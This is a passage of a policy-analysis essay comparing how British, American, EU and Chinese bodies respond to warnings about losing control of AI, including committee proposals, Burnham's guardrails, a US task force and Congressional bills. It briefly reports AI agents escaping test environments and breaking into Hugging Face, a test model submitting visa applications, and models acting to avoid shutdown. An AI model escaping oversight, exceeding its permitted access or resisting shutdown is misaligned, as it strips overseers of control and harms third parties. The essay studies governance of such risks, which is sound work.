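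The committee began its discussion of the dangers with misuse. It cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, about hostile actors' interest in using AI for attacks and biological weapons. It then discussed Chinese models with openly published weights, which are difficult to control once released. After that, it included loss of control in a list, between misuse and cyberattacks.

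The opening argument therefore relies more on misuse and trust than on loss of control, but the remedies are more balanced. Access, verification, reporting and the power to halt deployment would help against both misuse and loss of control. Containment mainly addresses loss of control, while safeguards for irreversible release mainly address misuse, because nobody can recall weights that criminals have already copied.

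Basing the case for the list on growth and trust makes it easier for sceptics about loss of control to support it. But if a year passes without an incident in the news, trust may recover and the reason to legislate will weaken, even if the systems are no easier to control.

The committee also proposed combining five approaches: targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It asked the government for a strategy explaining how these would fit together. The committee's proposals place loss of control at "recommended" on the five-step scale, and their safeguards are far more specific than those the science committee proposed in 2023. By convention, the government should reply by mid-January 2027.

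### Burnham's four guardrails

On 30 November, before the formal reply, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other Commons committees, that humans had to remain in control of AI. The day before, he had received a letter from the AI Security Institute's directors, whom *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) names as Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

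Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee and had asked the question, published a transcript of the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham read out the directors' view that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that this appears to be speeding up development. They considered it highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. They believed, again with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute added that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

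By Burnham's account, this letter and his recent conversations with AI companies and other leaders had prompted his statement. The summer's incident had put control on Parliament's agenda, but by November the prime minister was mainly worried about self-improvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails on which he wants international agreement:

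- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Byrne told Burnham that the guardrails echoed his committee's report, and the second and third do match its proposals on incidents and verification. But the committee wanted legal powers, while Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. Burnham's first guardrail also doesn't specify whether the user, the developer or the state should step in when a system goes wrong, whereas the committee would give the state the power to halt deployment.

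Burnham hopes to turn the guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The summit is due in Manchester that November, according to Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026). The G20 works by consensus, and its members include China and Russia as well as the United States, which voted against the UN panel's membership. A compact with firm duties would therefore be much harder to agree on than the Bletchley Declaration.

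The government did not announce a frontier AI bill alongside the guardrails. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order is defensible, because Britain cannot regulate American laboratories alone. But the EU already applies its rules to foreign companies that sell in its market, and Britain could demand access and incident reports on the same basis. If a bill waits for the Manchester summit, Parliament will not consider one before the end of 2027, more than three years after Labour promised binding rules in its manifesto.

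### What the British government has adopted

Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also gave the AI Security Institute the task of publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Control is therefore still classed as "assigned to a named actor", as it has been since 2021, though the task is now more specific.

The Budget also provided £500 million in new money for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office gave no breakdown, so the institute's share is unclear. Two of the three purposes concern attacks by people. A few days earlier, a cyberattack that officials believed AI had assisted had hit the Department for Work and Pensions and alarmed the government. Burnham told the MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks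 in November than in the previous six months combined.

The government also promised to pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten security rules for essential services, extend them to data centres and IT providers, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. The government describes the reporting duty as falling on the organisations that provide those services, so a hospital would have to report that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but the agent's developer probably would not have to report that the agent had escaped.

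### A task force of officials in Washington

The American response began in September, when Trump and the heads of several AI developers signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence". Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed it, while Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties or timetable.

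On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with these companies and with other groups, including operators of critical infrastructure and religious organisations. In late September Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the term now covers the whole field, and the force's name does not imply a particular concern with machines more intelligent than people.

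Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. The vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, are also members (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force is therefore not an expert commission. Its members can act immediately through their own departments, but it has no budget or statutory authority.

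The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, Semafor reported that day. Stan (2026) explains in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting started a 120-day period ending on about 12 February 2027. By then, the members are to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. According to a White House account of the meeting, they did not discuss new laws or rules.

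The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, most of whose members come from outside government, has been commissioned to report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last phrase could refer to stopping a capable autonomous system, deciding who may have access to a model, or deciding who answers for the damage it does. The council's assigned task on control is only to study the subject.

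### Incident reports without a legal duty

The task force's most concrete project is a reporting system that Michael will build to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (users getting round a model's safeguards). The leaders also warned AI companies that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

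The task force cannot back up that warning with a penalty, but Ferguson can, because the FTC can investigate companies and sue them under consumer protection law. He had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over agents that escaped from their test environments. This gives the government some leverage, but it may also discourage companies from reporting. A company that volunteers an embarrassing incident to the task force is also informing the head of an agency that could use the information against it. To avoid this problem, some aviation authorities protect pilots who report their own mistakes.

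According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have long had such a body, which can fine or expel members. Its power comes from a law that requires most brokers to join and from a public regulator that supervises it. Without a similar law and regulator for AI, a developer that disliked a containment standard could leave the body, much as Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign the accord.

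### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress had proposed measures with more legal force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, described three of them. None was law on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California's SB 53 would remain in force.

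| Proposal | Status | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | Revised proposal | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Proposal | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

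The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address loss of control. Requiring approval before a model's release would have come too late for the July incident, because the agents were still being trained and tested. Evaluators working inside OpenAI might have noticed the agents' message board before the agents reached Hugging Face. The liability rule would protect third parties such as Hugging Face. Limits on the growth of capabilities would address Burnham's concern about self-improvement if officials could measure that growth in time.

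The draft would take effect slowly, however, even though the institute says AI is already speeding up its own development. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in April 2027, most would not apply to companies until October 2028.

### A commission, or a reason to wait?

*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes another way to reach agreement. Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the commerce secretary and former head of the Markle Foundation, wants Congress to appoint a bipartisan commission of legislators, former officials, independent experts and representatives of the public and of companies, including AI developers. Within six months, it would deliver a first report on the government's role and capabilities, the responsibilities of developers and users and how to enforce them, sharing information about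 risks, and alliances with other countries. Baird mentions loss of human control only as a reason China might want an agreement too.

Baird argues from precedent. After the Cold War, a congressional commission proposed turning the intelligence agencies towards new threats such as terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a Markle task force worked out within six months how the agencies could share information, and some agencies began to follow its advice before the official 9/11 Commission had reported. She also thinks that an industry's warnings about its own products should settle whether government ought to act. They don't settle it, because companies may also welcome rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Seating developers on the commission would give them a say in its wording. Industry representatives in the EU's expert group had used such a position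 to get "red lines" removed.

The main objection to a commission is that it gives legislators a respectable reason to do nothing until it reports. Baird's second precedent, the 9/11 Commission, supports this objection more than it supports her case. Congress created the commission in November 2002, received its report in July 2004, and passed the main law based on its proposals that December, more than three years after the attacks. Congress already has three bills on frontier AI to choose from.

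Baird anticipates part of the objection, since she wants Congress to require embedded independent reviewers and government safety reviews without waiting for the commission. A commission can also influence laws before it finishes its work, as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence did when Congress adopted several of its early recommendations. A new commission could work on liability and treaties without causing delay if Congress first passed rules on access and incident reports. If Congress set up the commission instead of passing those rules, the federal government would depend on voluntary reports for at least another six months, even if the commission delivered its first report on time.

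## Why some warnings become recommendations and others do not

Since 2018, advisers to governments have considered much the same warnings about AI but made very different recommendations. The table shows the highest step that loss of control reaches in each main document.

| Highest step | Expert commissions and appointed advisers | Parliamentary committees, contractors and scientific panels | Governments, legislatures and standards bodies |
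|---|---|---|---|
| None | Germany's Data Ethics Commission, 2019; Britain's AI Council, 2021; NSCAI, 2021; US-China commission, 2024; Clifford's plan for Britain, 2025 | | US AI Action Plan, 2025 |
| Mentioned | Villani, 2018; final EU guidelines, 2019; Dutch WRR, 2021; French AI Commission, 2024 | Lords AI committee, 2018; Germany's Enquete Commission, 2020 | |
| Assessed | California working group, 2025 | *International AI Safety Report*, 2024–2026; UN panel, 2026 | British discussion paper, 2023 |
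| Recommended | Draft EU guidelines, 2018; China's expert committee, 2019; India's guidelines, 2025 | Commons science committee, 2023; Gladstone AI, 2024; Commons business committee, 2026 | China's safety framework, 2024–2026 |
| Assigned to a named actor | | | British strategy, 2021; AI Safety Institute, 2023; Burnham's guardrails, 2026 |
| Made binding | | | EU AI Act, 2024; California's SB 53, 2025 |

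Advisers cannot reach the top two steps on their own, yet none of the five government entries on those steps implemented an expert commission's recommendation about loss of control. Britain's AI Council had not raised the subject in 2021, the EU's expert group had deleted its own explanation of the danger, and California's experts proposed no safeguard specific to it. The questions are therefore why some advisers called for action and why some governments acted without such a call.

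### Six explanations

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The mandate | Bodies asked about growth leave loss of control out, and bodies asked about risk take it up | A body changes its position under the same mandate |
| Membership and the need for consensus | Disputed warnings shrink as members negotiate | A divided group agrees on a strong warning |
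| A named body able to act | Concerns get further where an agency has staff and powers | A government names an agency and little happens |
| An available instrument, such as model testing | Governments act once there is something specific to order or fund | They act before the instrument exists, or ignore it afterwards |
| Economic and geopolitical competition | Governments that fear falling behind avoid burdening their own companies | A body worried about rivals still asks for safeguards |
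| New capabilities or incidents | Advisers everywhere become more concerned at about the same time | Advisers with the same evidence disagree |

Political scientists have studied some of these causes in other fields. Hesstvedt and Christensen explain that politicians in Norway prefer to steer a commission through its mandate and membership because interfering later is risky. Professors do not depend on the government for their careers and can complain in public. Michael Mintrom and colleagues, whose work is summarised in IPAA's *New policy influence research highlights clear lessons for practice*, argue that governments can more easily carry out a change that fits their existing policies. That would help explain why human oversight, which built on EU data protection law, became law while the EU group's request for research on AGI did not.

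A government may also follow advisers because doing so helps it avoid a political dispute. The Political Quarterly's *Too many bodies* cites Britain's Low Pay Commission, which recommends the minimum wage rate. Labour governments liked its unanimous proposals because they fell between what the party's Blairite and trade union wings wanted. In 2015 a Conservative government that was not divided on the question set its own policy without waiting for the commission. Governor Newsom may have needed California's working group for a similar reason. He had just vetoed one AI safety bill, and the experts' report gave him grounds for signing a milder one.

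### One group, two drafts: the EU in 2018 and 2019

Between December 2018 and April 2019, the EU's expert group removed its account of how advanced AI might stop sharing human values, along with its request for research. Throughout this period, the group had a mandate that covered long-term policy and faced competition with the United States and China. No agency was ready to do the research at either date. Because none of these conditions changed, they do not explain the removal.

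The passage on long-term risk got shorter even after news of new capabilities, which should have had the opposite effect. On 14 February 2019, the day the group had planned to agree its first two chapters, OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 and withheld the full version for fear of misuse.

The explanation that fits best for why some warnings become recommendations is a commission's membership and its need for consensus. Other members said that two academics threatened to leave if the long-term concerns stayed in the text. When a group wants a joint text, a few determined members can get a passage removed if the others support it only mildly.

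Consensus does not always weaken a text. The US-China commission unanimously proposed a race to AGI, and the UN panel broadly agreed on its warning about control. The members of each body could agree on strong wording because they already shared the underlying view.

### One country, two dates: Britain in 2021 and 2023

Britain's 2021 strategy and its AI Safety Institute are on the same step, but only the institute had a large budget and specialist staff. Naming a body therefore achieves little unless it also gets staff, money and a task.

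The timing also counts against new capabilities as the main cause, since the March 2023 white paper played down AGI just after GPT-4 appeared. The government's language changed after Rishi Sunak met the heads of three AI companies in late May. According to the government's statement, reproduced in *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". No model released between the white paper and that meeting was a comparable advance on GPT-4. The same statement defended the white paper's approach as deliberately agile, so the meeting did not reverse policy at once.

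Competition does not explain the turn to safety research either, because ministers wanted Britain to lead in AI at both dates.

The availability of tests is a better explanation, and American policy that autumn gives it some support, because officials were most specific where they could set a number or commission an experiment. President Biden's executive order on AI was broad and mostly general, but CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* identifies biosecurity as one of the few subjects on which the order was specific. The order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data at a thousandth of the computing threshold for other models. Researchers at the RAND Corporation were already studying how much language models help people plan biological attacks.

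The comparison cannot separate the effect of the tests from the effect of the people who promoted them. Without advisers like Paul Christiano, whose group had tested GPT-4, ministers might not have known that such tests existed.

### Different bodies in one year: 2024

The French commission, Gladstone AI and the US-China commission had the same public evidence in 2024 but disagreed about catastrophic risk. Their disagreement weakens the idea that advisers simply respond to new capabilities.

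The conclusions of the French commission and Gladstone fit their mandates and their membership equally well. France had asked its commission for help in reaching the forefront of AI, while a State Department bureau had asked Gladstone whether to monitor AI as a danger. Several of the French members worked for AI companies, and Gladstone's founders had been warning officials about AI before they won the contract.

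A fourth body, a bipartisan group of four senators led by Chuck Schumer, published proposals on AI in May 2024. The senators wanted at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence, partly to keep the United States ahead. They also wanted Congress to examine "both the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks", as quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), and to base policy on the findings. Six months later, the US-China commission advised the same Congress to race to AGI and did not ask for a study of the risks. Both bodies were concerned about China, so competition with China did not by itself stop American advisers from taking AGI's dangers seriously.

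#### AI as a security threat

In international relations, "securitization" means treating an issue as a security threat, which can justify exceptional measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to 25 American texts from government, technical organisations, experts and the press. They sorted passages under 30 codes and distinguished two ways of talking about AI. Some texts named an adversary and called for urgent action, while others described diffuse risks that regulators could manage.

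An NSCAI report focused more on militarisation and less on regulation than Biden's executive order did. Militarisation accounted for 10.67% of the codes applied to the NSCAI report and 1.60% of those applied to the order, while regulation accounted for 3.34% and 20.32% respectively. The NSCAI report also mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to the issuing bodies' structures and mandates. They also considered whether it reflected a change of president, but found the evidence inconclusive. The release of ChatGPT between the two texts is another possible cause.

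According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), politicians who equate AI leadership with national security create a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". AI companies used this argument when the White House asked for comments on its action plan. Amazon, for example, told officials that open markets and "technological dynamism" would best serve the country's economic and security interests.

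Security concerns can also lead to safeguards. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a government that fears biological attacks may require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which would protect other countries too. The NSCAI, the most military-minded of the commissions, proposed that only humans authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Officials have reason to hurry their own engineers if they fear a rival's AI, but to restrain them if they fear that AI may help terrorists or escape its operators' control.

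Competition seems to have limited what governments imposed on companies more than what advisers were willing to write. Each version of China's safety framework since 2024 has given more attention to loss of control over AI, despite continuing rivalry with the United States, but the framework has stayed voluntary. *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes policy as moving back and forth between growth and control, which includes the party's control over information, depending on how leaders judge China's technology and economy.

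### Different bodies, one incident: 2026

Responses to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face differed at least as much as the 2024 reports did. The UN panel made no recommendations. A Commons committee proposed new laws, but Prime Minister Burnham wanted international principles first. President Trump set up a task force that cannot make rules, and the EU's AI Office questioned the companies within weeks.

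The incident put control on all these agendas but did not determine how anyone responded. The UN panel was silent on policy because of its mandate, but Burnham was also more cautious than the committee, even though a prime minister can propose whatever he likes. Competition does not fully explain the differences either, because European leaders also worry about falling behind, and their officials still questioned the American companies.

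The EU responded quickly because it already had a body able to act. The AI Office's enforcement powers had just taken effect, under a law the EU passed two years before the incident. If OpenAI's agents had escaped a year earlier, the same officials could not have compelled an answer.

Model testing had helped Britain to act in 2023, but it was less useful without legal powers. In 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's AI institute. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* says that Burnham was asked about this in the Commons, after an Anthropic researcher had put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security".

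#### When do governments listen during a crisis?

The best quantitative evidence on this question concerns COVID-19. Eichenberger, Varone and colleagues (2023), in *When do decision makers listen (less) to experts?*, followed 186 recommendations that a scientific task force made to the Swiss government between March 2020 and June 2021. By the end of that period, the government had carried out 35.5% of them fully, 21% partly and 43.5% not at all.

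The study measured the problem's urgency by the number of new hospital admissions on the day of each recommendation. In the spring of 2020, when the task force reported directly to the government's crisis unit, a rise from 6 to 47 admissions a day increased the estimated chance of full implementation from 32% to more than 67%. From late June 2020, the advice had to pass through the public health office first, and politicians and interest groups began to criticise the scientists openly. During this period, the same rise increased the estimated chance only from 24% to 26%.

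Eichenberger and colleagues conclude that a worsening crisis makes governments follow experts only if those experts have access and authority. They also found that the government was less likely to follow the task force's economic and social experts, who competed with business associations and trade unions for its attention. The government followed advice it had requested less often than unsolicited advice, perhaps because officials asked about the most controversial questions.

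Something similar may have happened with AI in 2026. Burnham received a letter from the AI Security Institute's directors and quoted it to MPs the next day, whereas the UN panel reports to a forum that next meets eight months after the panel's brief. AI companies also have ministers' attention, much as the Swiss business associations did. But the Swiss result comes from one country. The Swiss government also had to start consulting the cantons in June 2020, which could have made it slower to follow advice. And governments have no daily figure for loss of control comparable to hospital admissions.

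### What comparisons of national strategies measure

Other researchers have compared many national AI strategies, but none set out to explain how governments treat loss of control. Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, analysed the rhetoric of strategy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, then used its uncertain future to justify state leadership. They differed in the kind of society AI was supposed to help create. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such a vision becomes hard to abandon once governments spend heavily on it.

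The belief that AI is inevitable may have narrowed the remedies that officials considered. If AI is bound to arrive, they would naturally ask how to steer it, and a ban on large training runs, such as the one Gladstone proposed, would look futile. But this belief was common to all four countries, so it cannot explain why their advisers treated loss of control differently.

For *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) analysed 22 European strategies, conducted three interviews, and observed three committees drafting AI strategies over six months. They found that drafters deliberately used emotional language, setting fear against hope to create urgency. The fear may be of falling behind other countries, so an alarming passage does not necessarily express concern about AI itself. The study did not measure whether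 the language changed what readers did.

The broadest comparison is *How countries write their AI futures*, published by LSE Business Review. Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The countries fell into four clusters, which do not match the usual American, European and Chinese models. The United States is grouped with Britain, Italy, Sweden, Bangladesh and Brazil; China with India and Japan; and France and Germany with Saudi Arabia.

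These results are a good reason to distrust explanations based on geopolitical blocs. But they give little direct evidence on loss of control, because none of the eight themes is safety or control. A strategy that funds a laboratory to test for deception could score the same as one that ignores the subject. A country's position also depends on which document is scored. Antoine and Chalmers used the US action plan of 2025 and note that the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere.

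The choice of themes may matter just as much. Brookings' *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* rated 34 strategies on six attributes. It found identical profiles for Sweden and the United Arab Emirates, which Antoine and Chalmers put in different clusters. It also rated the United States high on every attribute and Canada low on every one. Newer strategies may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

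Official texts can also use the same terms for different things. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped how terms such as "safety" connect to other words in official EU, American and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025. They concluded that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as part of the infrastructure that the state manages. In their view, neither rivalry nor the choice of policy instruments fully explains why the three sets of rules differ.

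It is plausible that officials in different systems mean different things by words like "safety" and "controllability", but less so for loss of control in the narrow sense. The EU's AI Act repeats a phrase that China and the United States had both endorsed at Bletchley. China's 2026 framework and the UN panel's preliminary report both describe the same specific behaviour, in which models acted to avoid being shut down.

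### Industry, safety advocates or evidence?

Critics who blame industry for weak regulation have a good case, as the loss of the EU group's "red lines" suggests. Their argument is weaker for the warnings themselves, since academics appear to have led the opposition to the EU group's section on long-term risk, and several heads of AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

Other critics think that safety advocates gained too much influence. *Existential security* (2023) describes a small but fast-growing research field that had large funding from wealthy individuals and foundations, and whose ideas were entering mainstream politics. In *AI going rogue?* (2026), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil argue that such ideas already shape policy. They cite Yoshua Bengio's role in drafting the EU code, the Californian bill SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to write, and a 2023 speech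 in which European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction.

These examples show that advocates had access, but their success was mixed, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Another of the paper's examples is mistaken. Bareis and colleagues write that the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential risk agenda to the centre of American policy. Andreessen's manifesto attacks caution about AI, and Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* uses it to represent the people who want AI development to go faster.

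Influence is undue only if it leads governments to act without good reasons, so Bareis and colleagues also examined the research behind the warnings. Their review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk found many bold claims with little support, and little attention to institutions or the power of large companies. The criticism is useful, especially for the older literature. But they searched for papers in September 2024, using terms such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI", so they would have missed later experiments and any study of deception or shutdown that did not use such terms.

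A related complaint is that talk of extinction helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that executives are not the only prominent voices and that companies in other markets behave similarly. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a content analysis of the Swedish debate after ChatGPT, found that an academic elite led it, with academics more prominent than politicians. Leading the debate did not guarantee results, since Sweden still had no AI safety institute when its commission reported in November 2024.

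Oldenburg and Papyshev fear that strong stories about AI leave too few policy options. They compared one text from each of three camps: existential risk researchers, accelerationists like Andreessen, and critics of AI's present harms. They argue that the existential risk camp wants central control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critics of present harms see reform as futile. One text per camp is a small basis for a claim about policy, and legislators have not always chosen between the camps. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers both discrimination in hiring and loss of control.

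Advisers may have followed the evidence, but that explains the growing detail of official texts better than it explains who acted first. Between 2024 and 2026, both the *International AI Safety Report* and China's safety framework moved from hypothetical dangers towards observed behaviour. Yet Britain assigned the problem to an office in 2021, when the evidence was thin, and the US-China commission ignored better evidence in 2024.

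Evidence and advocacy are compatible explanations. Safety advocates helped develop the tests that produced much of the later evidence, and companies gave researchers access to the models. A minister who read the results in 2026 was responding to evidence that existed partly because advocates had earlier persuaded someone to fund it.

### Few cases and private meetings

The opening table has 28 entries, which is few for testing six explanations, since six causes that are each either present or absent can combine in 64 ways. The entries are also not independent, because nine are British and people such as Bengio worked on more than one of the documents. The sample leaves out many countries whose governments never asked experts about AI, so it cannot show what happens without advisers.

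Several causes usually changed together, as they did in Britain in 2023, so their effects are hard to separate. The 2019 comparison makes this easier because so much stayed the same, but most of what is known about it comes from members who disliked the result.

It would help if researchers did a study like the Swiss one, listing every recommendation on controlling AI, including those that governments ignored, and recording who made it, whether the advisers had direct access to ministers, and what happened within two years. The NSCAI would be a practical place to start, because EPIC's lawsuit made many of its records public.
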